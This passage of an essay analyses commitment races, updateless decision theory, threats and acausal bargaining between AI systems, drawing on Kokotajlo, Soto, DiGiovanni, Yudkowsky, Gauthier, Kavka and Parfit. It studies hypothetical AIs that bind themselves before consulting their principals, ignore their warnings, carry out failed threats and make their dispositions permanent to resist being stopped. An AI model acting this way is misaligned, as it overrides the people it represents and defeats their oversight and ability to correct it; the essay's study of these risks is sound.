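Kokotajlo thinks repeated dealings may not help either, and he cites the folk theorem from game theory. In a repeated game, almost any division can be stable if each player expects to suffer for departing from it. The theorem doesn't predict which division the players will settle on. Kokotajlo himself adds the claim that the earlier committer gets its favourite, which is plausible only if the other side adapts.

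### The order of learning

An agent commits "first" here if it binds itself before it learns what the other has done, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the other at its own pace and makes choices along the way.

Suppose one AI starts running in 2040 and spends fifty years working out what other civilisations might be like. A second AI starts in 2080 and, in its first hour, before it has thought about anybody else, commits itself never to accept less than nine tenths of anything. In 2090 the older AI deduces that the younger one exists and has made this commitment. The older AI has not committed itself to anything, so it takes the remaining tenth, which makes it the second mover even though it started forty years earlier.

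An agent can't win a commitment race simply by thinking faster, and thinking can make it lose. To predict a rival well, an agent has to work out what the rival has committed to, and a consequentialist that knows about a commitment will adapt to it. So each agent has a reason to bind itself while it is still ignorant, and the agent that has thought least about the other may come out ahead.

### Chicken with numbers

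Suppose that the payoffs in Chicken, written for you, are as follows. The rival's payoffs are the mirror image.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3 | 1 |
| You go straight | 4 | −10 |

You can commit now to going straight, or you can wait and see what the rival has done. Let q be the probability that the rival has also committed to going straight. Assume that an uncommitted rival yields to a committed one, and that two uncommitted drivers both swerve. Then committing is worth

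4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q,

and waiting is worth

3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q.

Committing is better when 4 − 14q is greater than 3 − 2q, that is, when q is below 1/12, or about 8%. If you think there is a 5% chance that the rival has committed, committing is worth 3.3 and waiting 2.9, so you commit. If the rival also puts the chance at 5%, it commits too. You then crash and each get −10, when you would each have got 3 if you had both waited.

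Both drivers calculated correctly but misjudged each other. Better estimates would reduce the risk of a crash but not remove it. Even if both know exactly how the other chooses, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 1/12. Each then has an expected payoff of about 2.83, and they crash on average once in every 144 encounters. That is a small loss over many games of Chicken but a terrible one if a crash means war between two civilisations. However, a worse crash also makes committing less attractive. If the payoff from a crash is −100 instead of −10, committing is worthwhile only when q is below about 1%.

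The result depends heavily on the assumption that uncommitted rivals always yield. Suppose instead that they yield with probability y and otherwise go straight. Even if you are certain that the rival hasn't committed, committing is now worth 14y − 10, which is more than 3 only if y is above 13/14. With these payoffs, there would be no reason to race if uncommitted drivers refused to swerve slightly more than one time in 14. Much of the disagreement about commitment races is about what sort of agents the racers expect to meet.

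### Many commitments at once

A CDT agent that rewrites itself to be updateless gains only from predictions made after the rewrite, so it has reason to do it soon. Kokotajlo points out that going updateless is like making a great many commitments at once. It binds the agent in every situation, including ones it has not yet imagined, while an ordinary commitment covers a single situation, such as a rival crossing a particular line. If the agent goes updateless on a Monday, it will still be negotiating a thousand years later based on what it happened to believe about other agents that Monday.

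Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real agent can't work out everything that follows from its initial beliefs, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other programs will do before it fixes its standpoint. Acausal bargaining makes this decision harder. If others are modelling the agent's thoughts and acting on what they find, it can't bluff, and on Kokotajlo's account it is under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

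People can escape the consequences of rash vows because they can break them. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had no way to bind himself. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy.

Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an agent can be trapped by its prior. Using the Chicken numbers, suppose an AI goes updateless while it puts q at 5%. It values going straight whatever it learns at 3.3. Looking first and swerving if the rival has committed is worth 2.9 at best, and only 1 if the rival foresees this policy and goes straight to take advantage. So the AI adopts the first policy. Years later it gets strong evidence that the rival is 95% likely to have committed. Going straight is now worth −9.3 and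 swerving about 1.1. An agent free to reconsider would swerve, but the updateless AI keeps going, because it decided from its prior, when it knew least, not to let this kind of evidence change its action. Warnings from its principals won't change its decision either.

One commenter under Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent ignores what it observes when judging policies but always takes account of what it works out by thinking. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that observation and calculation can be sharply separated, and that other agents would accept the same restriction. An agent that refuses to commit before it has thought is safe if all the others refuse too. If they don't, they can commit early and wait for it to learn of their commitments.

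### Two ideas of a fair share

The agents in Chicken know they are gambling, but a commitment race can also go wrong between agents that want only a fair deal. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they discover the difference, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

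The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable proposals from economics for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two solutions give the same division in symmetric situations but can differ in asymmetric ones.

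Suppose A and B get nothing if they fail to agree, and the best available deals lie on the curve

u_B = 1 − u_A²,

where u_A and u_B are their gains. To find the Nash solution, maximise u_A(1 − u_A²). The maximum is where 1 − 3u_A² = 0, which gives A 0.577 and B 0.667. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, note that each side could at most have hoped for 1, so both must get the same amount. Solving u = 1 − u² gives each of them 0.618.

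If A insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, B can get at most 0.618, which is less than the 0.667 it considers fair. If B gets 0.667, A can get at most 0.577, so no division satisfies both. They disagree about roughly 0.04 of A's gain and 0.05 of B's, but if both have committed to fight rather than accept less, each loses its entire gain. If A had favoured the Nash solution and B the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their demands would have been compatible, with a little left over.

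Each side in the clash favours the standard of fairness that gives it more. Some agents may choose their standards for that reason, but two AIs that picked theirs honestly, years before they knew whom they would meet, could also clash this way by chance.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) discusses a procedure from Yudkowsky that would soften such a clash. Each side starts from the outcome it thinks fair, then lists others that are progressively worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with your own payoff given first. If the other side thinks the fair outcome is (98, 102) and its list continues (97, 100), (96, 98), the lists meet at (96, 98). Each side would have done better by accepting the other's terms, which would have given you 98 and the other side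 100. So neither side gains by insisting on a standard that favours itself, and they avoid war.

Getting both sides to agree to the procedure is difficult. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is war. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly will know that a disagreement is no longer catastrophic and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had refused, which is hard.

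### Why shared values don't help

The calculation for Chicken doesn't depend on whose interests the payoffs measure. An AI that wants exactly what humanity wants would put humanity's gains and losses in the table and reach the same threshold of 1/12. Alignment makes the AI care about the right outcomes, but whether it commits depends on its estimate of q, which is a belief about another agent.

Caring about people can put the AI at a disadvantage. Suppose the rival values only paperclips and loses little in a crash, so that its payoff there is 0 instead of −10. This rival does better by committing whenever q is below one half. The AI that values human lives loses far more in a crash, so it will commit over a narrower range of q, and a well-informed rival knows this.

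Kokotajlo remarks that if we built a value-aligned AI that got into fights across the multiverse with other value systems, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer instead. He doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that an enemy would have to hurt people to punish an AI that cares about them, whereas it would punish a paperclip maximizer by destroying paperclips or preventing their production, which matters to nobody else. A world full of paperclips contains nothing that people value, but it might still be better than a war in which enemies cause suffering on purpose. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such a war is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

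The race also affects whether the AI represents its principals. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the rival has committed. On their figures, committing is worth 1.2 and waiting 2.6, so they would reject the policy if asked. The AI puts the chance at 5% and commits. It fails to represent them because its prior differs from theirs, and the race gives it a reason not to find this out. A long discussion with them about whether to commit would probably involve thinking about the rival, which the AI is trying to put off until it has bound itself.

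### Whether capable agents would race

Kokotajlo argues that even a powerful AI might commit foolishly, because it may have to commit before it has become wise. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and each can either pass, so that the pot grows, or stop and take the larger share. Both would gain if they kept passing for a while, but each fears that the other will stop first, and standard reasoning leads the first player to stop at once. Similarly, all the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the rest. One drawback of a strict rule against early commitments is that it would also rule out the early insurance deals that Forethought describes.

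Others point out that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might differ. An AI could make a lifelong commitment by altering its own code, whereas a person can hardly make one at will. Other agents could inspect the code, so the commitment would be easier to believe. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than any human, and may not think they live among other powerful agents who will notice weakness. He adds that people do fight when no authority restrains them. He also says we may hope, but should not assume, that an AI gullible enough to join a race would be too gullible to be dangerous.

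Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid commitment races. According to DiGiovanni, Yudkowsky argues in part that because the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a good solution, we should suspect that bargaining has one too. In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid of information. He argued that such an agent simply responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant unless it faces a perverse counterpart that would accept a loss to punish it for knowing something.

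Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn. He worries about how they decide beforehand which facts will be allowed to affect which actions. If your action depends on what a rival does, you can avoid a crash, but the rival may exploit the dependence. The best degree of dependence varies with what you believe about other agents, and no rule gives the right answer for every prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash, even though each has followed its theory exactly.

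The game of Chicken illustrates this dispute. Suppose the AI believes there is a 5% chance that the rival has committed if the AI waits. If the two agents reason alike, the AI's decision to commit is evidence that the rival has committed too. If that evidence raises the chance to 8%, committing is no longer worth it. So a small resemblance is enough to make waiting better, and if the agents are close copies, they will both wait and get 3 each. This favours Yudkowsky. But the AI might instead believe that the rival is modelling it and will yield if it finds a commitment. Then the AI's commitment makes the rival less likely to commit, and committing looks even better. Evidence could settle which belief is true, but the AI forms its belief before it has much evidence.

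DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he thinks some arguments for this conclusion are overconfident, and he particularly disputes the common advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this solves the problem only if nearly every agent in a high-stakes negotiation follows the same policy, or if the others adapt to yours. There is little reason to expect them to adapt. You refused to let your demand depend on theirs so that they couldn't exploit you, and they could reason the same way.

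He also does not think agents will all arrive at one procedure just because they are intelligent. The best bargaining method depends on whom you bargain with, whereas in most subjects better reasoners converge on the methods that work best. AIs with different histories of smaller negotiations could therefore learn different lessons. Even two agents that accept the same decision theory may model a situation differently or attend to different evidence.

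He also separates bargaining from the problems that clever agents are known to solve. In a prisoner's dilemma, the two sides agree on which outcome to aim for. If they can read each other's programs, each can run one that cooperates only if the other's does, and an ordinary CDT agent could do this. In Chicken, the two programs have no single outcome to aim for, because three outcomes (3 for each side, 4 for one and 1 for the other, or the reverse) can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. An AI could therefore be superb at science and cooperation and still do badly in a commitment race. In a reply to a commenter, DiGiovanni warns that people could also build their own mistakes about commitments into early AIs.

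He grants that an updateless agent that remains open to ideas it had missed would avoid some blunders, such as a war that starts because one side had never heard of the other's bargaining solution. But if two such agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken, and each will go straight if its prior assigns a high enough probability to the other swerving.

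Greater intelligence may not close the gap, because the opponents become more intelligent too. Soto points out that as an AI improves, it becomes easier for it to beat a human at Go or turn the solar system into computers, but not to beat a copy of itself at Go. He thinks reliable coordination is more like playing against the copy, since smarter agents find better ways to cooperate but also cleverer ways to take a slightly larger share for themselves. Cooperation might improve faster, but he has not found a convincing argument that it would.

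Soto is not wholly pessimistic. Another commenter suggested a "logical handshake", in which each agent carries out its part of a joint plan once it is confident the others will do the same. Soto replied that this could well work if the agents start out feeling safe enough to think about each other, and that it was among the likelier routes to coordination. An agent that starts out suspicious may never think about its rivals long enough to attempt a handshake. He thinks the theoretical obstacle can't be removed for every possible prior, but practical measures might shrink it a great deal for the priors that real systems have.

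### A solution and its retraction

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post of 12 April 2025, argues that the races are harmless for an artificial superintelligence (ASI) because it has no need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it learns the other side's commitment, which it would do by simulating the other side in detail. Until it runs that simulation, it can think for as long as it likes, provided its thinking doesn't become too elaborate for others to simulate. If this were right, an AI could finish consulting its principals before it simulated any other agent.

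The post also gives a rule for limiting the damage when commitments overlap. Two sides each commit to a share of a pie without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 49%, each gets 49%. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. These further cuts increase both shortfalls and so trigger more cuts, until each side is left with 47%. Without the second penalty, a side could demand 70% at no risk, because it would gain if the other side asked for only 30% and otherwise do no worse than with a modest demand.

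Under this rule, both sides lose little when their demands overlap slightly, but the losses grow quickly. If both sides demand d%, each ends up with 200 − 3d, so each extra point they demand reduces each side's share by three points. Demands of 55% leave each side with 35%, demands of 60% leave 20%, and demands of two thirds leave nothing. The rule prevents disaster only if the two sides already have similar ideas about what to ask for. The author expected superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well, which assumes much of what the argument needed to prove.

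On 13 April the author lowered the chance that the solution works to 75%, having noticed that an agent, before committing, might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. This is a serious concession, because anyone who thinks carefully about bargaining with a rival will form some picture of the rival.

On 16 April the author raised a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose a rival has turned itself into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum written on it, which nobody can persuade or bargain down. You have committed never to give in to such rivals, but you consider an exception for any that became rocks before they could have known you would yield. The exception saves you from pointless fights with these rocks and seems to create no new rocks, since it excludes any agent that became one because of the exception. It therefore looks like an improvement, and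 every sensible agent might adopt it. But then an agent that turns itself into a rock early, before it understands why this is a good idea, gets what it demands, so committing in ignorance is an advantage again.

The author still thought the pie rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer claimed that resisting the other side's influence was easy.

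## Threats and refusals to give in

An AI representing humanity could threaten a rival and bind itself to follow through. It could also face a rival that has done the same, and have to decide whether to give in. People might object to the AI carrying out a threat because it would be doing harm in their name. They might also object to it refusing to give in, because it would be letting others do harm that it could have prevented by giving in.

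In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) calls a warning a threat only if the target would rather give in than suffer the retaliation, and retaliating would leave the threatener worse off than letting the matter drop. In his example, two farmers share a lane, and one wants to stop helping with its upkeep. The other replies that he will then let the lane fall apart, although he would rather maintain it alone than have no lane. If he had been going to abandon the lane anyway, he would be making a prediction rather than a threat.

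### What a threat is worth

Suppose the AI demands something worth 10 to humanity, carrying out the threat would cost humanity 5, and there is a 60% chance that the rival yields. The policy is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4,

while making no threat is worth 0. If the rival yields with probability p, the value is 15p − 5, which is positive whenever p is above one third. So the AI could have reason to make the threat even if it expected the rival to refuse.

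In the other 40% of cases, the AI gets nothing and must then lose 5 by doing harm that no longer achieves anything. Backing down would avoid that loss, but if the rival could foresee this, it would never yield, and the policy would be worth nothing. The calculation resembles the one in Omega's offer, except that the person who pays Omega loses only money. Here, people would watch their own representative do harm for no gain, which is when they are most likely to object.

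Some of these objections would mean that the AI had the wrong numbers. The loss of 5 has to cover everything the principals mind about the harm, including what happens to bystanders on the rival's side. If the principals would put that loss at 20, the policy is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and an AI that had asked them would not have made the threat. Others might accept the 5 but object to taking 10 from somebody by force, and so would dislike the policy even when it works.

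*Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a failed threat can also have ordinary benefits, since it makes later threats more credible and may earn the threatener fear or respect, as in the mafia. But according to the essay, these signalling effects are probably bad for the threatener in most cases. If the encounter happens only once and nobody else is watching, they disappear, and the only reason left to follow through is that the policy of doing so looked good beforehand.

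### The paradoxes of deterrence

Governments have relied on a policy like this for decades. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose the bluff. But if the attack came, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation's leaders know that they would then have conclusive moral reasons not to fire.

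Kavka assumes that when an enormous amount is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences. It follows that the leaders should form the intention to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts a principle that most moral philosophers have taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka argues that intentions normally matter because of the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention itself changes what the adversary does, and if it works, the leaders never retaliate.

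He then argues that rational and morally good leaders couldn't form the intention to fire. They could pledge to fire, but they couldn't intend to if they knew they would have conclusive reasons not to. To protect their people, they would have to try to corrupt themselves, perhaps through re-education, until they cared more about revenge than about innocent lives, and leaders who were already that corrupt would be wrong to reform.

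Conflict theorists had suggested an easier way to make a threat of retaliation credible, which is to hand control of the weapons to someone eager to punish an attack or to a machine programmed to retaliate. An updateless AI could do the machine's job without anyone corrupting it. It judges its policy from its prior, so it has no reason to reconsider when deterrence fails. A nation that installs such a machine knows what it has installed, but people might not discover that their AI was prepared to retaliate until it did so. Even if they found out early, Kavka's reasoning suggests they might be wrong to remove the policy while it was still preventing a catastrophe.

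Kavka's argument supports far fewer threats than the expected-value calculation does. He restricts his assumption to cases where people will probably suffer serious injustice unless the agent acts, where the agent runs at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, and where the intention is very likely to deter the offence. A threat that fails 40% of the time and aims only at a gain of 10 meets none of these conditions. Kavka adds that real cases will be rare because bluffing is usually likely to work. It would be less likely to work for an AI whose rivals could inspect its code.

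### Whether to carry out a failed threat

Kavka was writing about morality, whereas Gauthier asks whether following through can be rational for an agent who only wants its own life, or the world as it sees it, to go as well as possible. Gauthier had defended deterrence more than once. On his earlier account, an agent whose threat has failed asks whether it was right to issue the threat, given what it knew then, and carries the threat out if so. This is very close to updateless choice, although Gauthier let the agent reconsider if its circumstances turned out quite different from those it had expected. He abandoned this account in *Assure and Threaten*.

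Gauthier still thought that people should keep a promise even when they would be better off breaking it. Suppose my crops are ready next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if I sincerely assure you that I will help you in return. I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so my reputation doesn't matter. Once you have helped me, I would be better off not helping you. But even if I do help you, I end up better off than if I had never given the assurance, because you helped me with my harvest. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for me to help you.

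Gauthier says the same about Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich scholar will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. He thinks you should drink it, since you are better off ill with a million dollars than you would have been if you had never formed the intention.

By contrast, if the AI in the numerical example carries out a failed threat, humanity ends up at −5 instead of the 0 it would have had without the threat. Gauthier's revised test allows an agent to act on a costly commitment only if it still expects to do better than it would have done without the commitment. A single failed threat can't pass this test, and an agent that knows this can't sincerely make the threat.

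Gauthier thinks carrying out a failed threat can be rational if it belongs to a general policy of making threats that leaves the threatener better off than never making any. If an AI makes ten threats, gains 60 from the six that work, and loses 20 carrying out the other four, it ends up 40 better off. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. He thinks such policies may make sense only when some of the other parties are less than fully rational, since fully rational targets might respond by resisting all threats.

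Gauthier's test rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the threatener if they failed. Suppose a threat gains 10 with probability 99.9% and loses 1,000 otherwise. Its expected value is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99, so an updateless AI would make the threat and carry it out if it failed. Under Gauthier's test, the AI would carry it out only if its policy of making threats had gained more than 1,000, which would require more than a hundred successes of this size. Otherwise it would back down, so it couldn't sincerely make the threat.

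Gauthier admits that, under his test, a rational agent couldn't make an apocalyptic threat even when it might be the only thing that would save the agent from serious misfortune. He also gives the example of a promise to return somebody's help. The help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to you and is otherwise worth nothing, while doing without it is worth 5. The promise is worth 6.4 on average, but if you were unlucky, you would be worse off than if you had never promised, so you would break your word. The other person would foresee this and refuse to help. Omega's request has the same structure. Paying on tails leaves you $100 poorer than if you had never been disposed to pay, so an agent that applied Gauthier's test to that one request would keep its money.

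Advocates of updateless theories would consider this a defect, but it may be an advantage for the people an AI represents, because the AI would stop carrying out threats before those people had lost more from them than they had gained. The test does nothing for the people being threatened, though, and an AI that had already gained from many threats could do a great deal of damage before it had to stop.

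Derek Parfit thought that even Gauthier's defence of promises went too far. His *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) argues against the earlier view that it is rational to act on any disposition that is good for you to have. In a case taken from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing that threats are now pointless, gets ready to leave. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational. He regards such acts as unwelcome side effects of a useful state of mind.

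The philosopher David Lewis likewise argues that it can be rational to intend nuclear retaliation and still irrational to carry it out. His *Devil's Bargains* sides with Kavka against Gauthier, and adds that when the stakes are high enough, it makes no difference whether one asks what is rational or what is right.

If Parfit and Lewis are correct, people could think it wise to have built an AI that retaliates and still consider every retaliation irrational. They could then stop the AI without contradicting themselves, if they still had the power to do so. Parfit's drug wears off once the robber has gone, and he argues against Gauthier that it is rational to lose a disposition when it becomes disastrous. A rival that expected the AI's resolve to wear off when its threat failed would ignore the threat, so an AI that wanted to be believed would try to make its disposition permanent.

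### Threatening an AI through the people it cares about

A robber can threaten a father through his children because he loves them. Rivals of an AI that cares about every human could likewise threaten any of billions of people, most of whom would have no part in the AI's negotiations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving the AI a decoy goal for threats to target instead. A simpler policy is never to give in to threats.

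Refusing to give in to threats can protect people. An agent that gives in gives others a reason to extort it, and if every rival knew that humanity's AI would never give in, threatening it would gain them nothing. Suppose that an AI that gives in would face ten threats a century, and humanity would lose 1 unit of value each time. An AI that refuses would face only one threat, from a rival that misjudged it, and the rival would carry it out, doing 6 units of harm. Over the century, humanity would lose 10 units if its AI gave in and 6 if it refused.

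Yet nearly all of that 6 falls on the hostages, whom the AI could have saved at a loss of 1. If nobody could tell in advance who the hostages would be, people might well agree to the policy, and the hostages' later objections would count as regret. But people could often guess. A colony on the border with a hostile AI is in much more danger than the cities behind it, and the colonists could reasonably reject the policy before any threat had been made. The AI would then be representing humanity on average while leaving identifiable people who had rejected the policy worse off.

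Parfit tells a story about how absurd unconditional refusal can become. You and I are on a desert island, where you keep threatening to explode a bomb to make me your slave. To stay free, I turn myself into someone who ignores threats. This works until, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I hand over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so I would soon be free if I gave you the coconut, but I ignore the threat and we both die. Gauthier had once accepted that ignoring such a threat would be rational in a version of the story without the rescue party. He pointed out that I might reasonably have thought that any exception, even for disastrous threats, would weaken my protection, because if you knew I would yield to those, you would make one every time.

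### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky proposes a rule between always giving in to threats and never giving in. It appears in *planecrash*, a work of fiction, and Mikhail Samin explains it in the LessWrong post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers you part of a pie worth 10. If you accept, you each get your share, and if you refuse, you both get nothing. Suppose that 5 is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, you always accept 5 or more, and you accept a lower offer just often enough that the proposer does slightly worse on average than by offering 5. Refusing every offer below 5 would also give the proposer a reason to be fair, but you would get nothing from any proposer who wasn't.

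If the proposer offers you 2 out of 10, they keep 8 if you accept. Accepting with probability 5/8 would give them 8 × 5/8 = 5 on average, the same as a fair offer, so you accept with a probability below 5/8 to make the low offer worse for them. At 0.6, the proposer expects 4.8 and you expect 1.2.

| Offer to you | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just below | Your average payoff, just below |
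|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.56 |

The rule tolerates honest disagreement. If a proposer sincerely thinks 4 is a fair offer, you still make a deal about five times in six.

Samin applies the same method to Chicken. With the payoffs from the previous section, you would refuse to swerve slightly more than one time in 14, which is also the rate that removed the reason for the race in that section.

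The required chance is small because the crash is so bad for the rival. Suppose a threatener gains 10 if you yield and loses c if it has to carry out the threat. It expects to lose by threatening if you refuse with a probability above 10/(10 + c), which is about 9% if c is 100, two thirds if c is 5 and 91% if c is 1. A rival that cares only about paperclips may lose very little by killing people, so an AI that followed the rule would refuse such a rival nine times out of ten. The formula leaves out how much the hostages suffer by design, because an AI that refused less often when the stakes for people were higher would give rivals a reason to raise them.

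Would principals accept this? When the offer is 2 and the AI accepts with probability 0.6, the pie is lost 40% of the time. Every loss looks like pure waste once it has happened, because taking the 2 would have been better. To see whether the policy is worth it, suppose that a fraction s of proposers adapt to the AI. They offer 5 to an AI that follows the rule and 2 to one that accepts everything. The rest always offer 2. The rule is then worth

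5s + 1.2(1 − s) = 1.2 + 3.8s,

which is more than 2 if s is above about 21%. Many people would take that bet with money.

An AI's principals might not take this gamble with the future of humanity. They might think that a fifth of the available stars was nearly as good as half of them, and that getting nothing was a catastrophe. If they value the half at 1 and the fifth at 0.9, accepting the poor offer is worth 0.9, and the rule is worth s + 0.54(1 − s), where s is the share of proposers who adapt to it. At least 78% of proposers then have to adapt before the rule is better. An AI that valued stars in proportion to their number would put that threshold at 21%, so if 50% of proposers adapted, it would follow a rule that its principals would have rejected on reading the terms. Even principals who agreed with its arithmetic might not want an AI to draw lots over their lives. One commenter under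 Samin's post asked how anybody could announce such a procedure in real life without getting into trouble for gambling with people's lives.

### Rivals that do not adapt

DiGiovanni and the rule's defenders disagree about the value of s. His doubt that others will adapt to a fair policy applies here too, since a counterpart may have committed earlier, expecting most agents to give in. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones, but he thinks the range of possible minds is too wide for anyone to be confident of this.

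A commenter replied that agents might study one another's code and see that excessive demands would fail. DiGiovanni answered that a threatener could equally well commit first and expect its target to see that refusal would fail. He also doesn't think experience would have taught agents to be fair in such cases, because agents learn to make fair commitments when others see them and respond. An agent gains nothing from a commitment that its counterpart hasn't seen before making a demand.

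A commenter on Samin's post thinks the same symmetry between target and threatener holds for threats in general. Some factor, such as cooperation among the targets, might make a world without threats more likely, but another might make it less likely.

Samin's best reply is that the rule doesn't require you to determine what the rival does. You accept an offer of 4 slightly less than five times in six, whether the proposer is open to persuasion, committed itself long ago, or is a stone with "Threat" written on it. A rival that committed in advance gets less on average than it would have got by being fair, and you still accept most of the time. So you lose little to the rivals that didn't adapt, and the others have no reason to become like them.

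This is a good reply for the ultimatum game and Chicken, and it makes DiGiovanni's objection much less alarming than it would be against an AI that never gave in. The reply is weaker when the threatener loses little by carrying out its threat. The AI refuses the paperclip rival nine times out of ten, so if that rival committed without considering how the AI would respond, the AI's policy failed to deter the threat and the hostages will probably die. The policy may have deterred other rivals, but neither the AI nor its principals can count the threats that were never made.

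Commenters also asked what an agent following the rule should do about a boulder rolling towards its car. Samin replied that you swerve if the boulder is natural, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to come your way, but not if somebody turned into a boulder because they expected drivers to swerve. The AI therefore has to know why its rival is inflexible. An AI that mistook a natural boulder for a disguised threat would crash needlessly, and one that made the opposite mistake would swerve and reward the person who made the threat. Another commenter pointed out that you can't ignore a bank that says it will repossess your house. Once the borrower has stopped paying, repossession is in the bank's interest, so by Gauthier's definition the bank's warning isn't a threat either.

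Nobody in the discussion derived these recommendations from a formal theory. When asked whether such a theory existed, a commenter recalled hearing Yudkowsky call it an open problem.

The rule also assumes that refusing an offer ends the negotiation. Suppose a proposer opens by demanding 9 and, if you refuse, falls back to an even split. If you accept the first offer about half the time, the proposer averages 7 and you average 3. Refusing only unfair later offers wouldn't prevent this, because the even split is fair. You could refuse every later offer, but you would also turn away a counterpart who had learned something new and come back in good faith with better terms. Samin suggests refusing all opening offers, explaining the rule, and drawing lots only when the other side has reached its final offer. A commenter objected that you often can't tell whether a new offer reflects new information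 or is a bargaining tactic.

If you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs, you can't work out how often to refuse, and Samin advises never giving in. Humanity's AI might often be in this position, because it would know least about rivals built or evolved far away. If it followed Samin's advice, it would always refuse these rivals instead of using the lottery, and the hostages' survival would depend on whether the rival was bluffing.

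## Concessions to agents who cannot be observed

An AI that represents humanity might also give up resources when nobody has threatened it. The other party could be too far away to send a signal, or could belong to a history that went differently from ours. Anything humanity received in exchange would also be in that distant place or other history, so the people who gave up the resources would not see any benefit.

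### A deal between success and failure

Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will align very capable AI, in which case humanity gets all the resources within its reach. Otherwise, a misaligned AI that wants paperclips takes everything. Under the deal, humanity's AI turns 4% of the resources into paperclips if alignment succeeds, and the misaligned AI leaves 4% to people if alignment fails. The two AIs never meet, since each holds power only in the history where the other doesn't, so each has to work out what the other would have done.

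Let humanity value a share s of the resources at √s. Everything is then worth 1, a quarter is worth 0.5 and 4% is worth 0.2, so the first few stars matter far more than the last few. Without the deal, humanity's expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50,

and with the deal it is

0.5 × √0.96 + 0.5 × √0.04 ≈ 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.59.

People buy fire insurance for the same reason. But insurers pay out in the world where the customer lives, and here the benefit goes to people in the other history. Once humanity has succeeded, it gives up about 0.02 under the deal and gets nothing back. An updateless AI honors the deal anyway, just as it would pay Omega when the coin lands tails.

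The result depends on how people value large amounts and on the prior chance of success.

| Value of a share s | Chance of success | No deal | 4% for 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| √s | 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| s | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| s² | 50% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| √s | 95% | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The square root of resources is a reasonable guess at how much many people value them. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, remarks that we would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred, and by the square root the sure galaxy is worth ten times as much. But total utilitarians, who think that twice the resources can hold twice the happiness, gain nothing from the deal. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a deal of this kind but concedes that total utilitarians should dislike his version, because humanity gives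 up more than it gets back. He also quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, who guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. People with that view would expect to lose by the deal.

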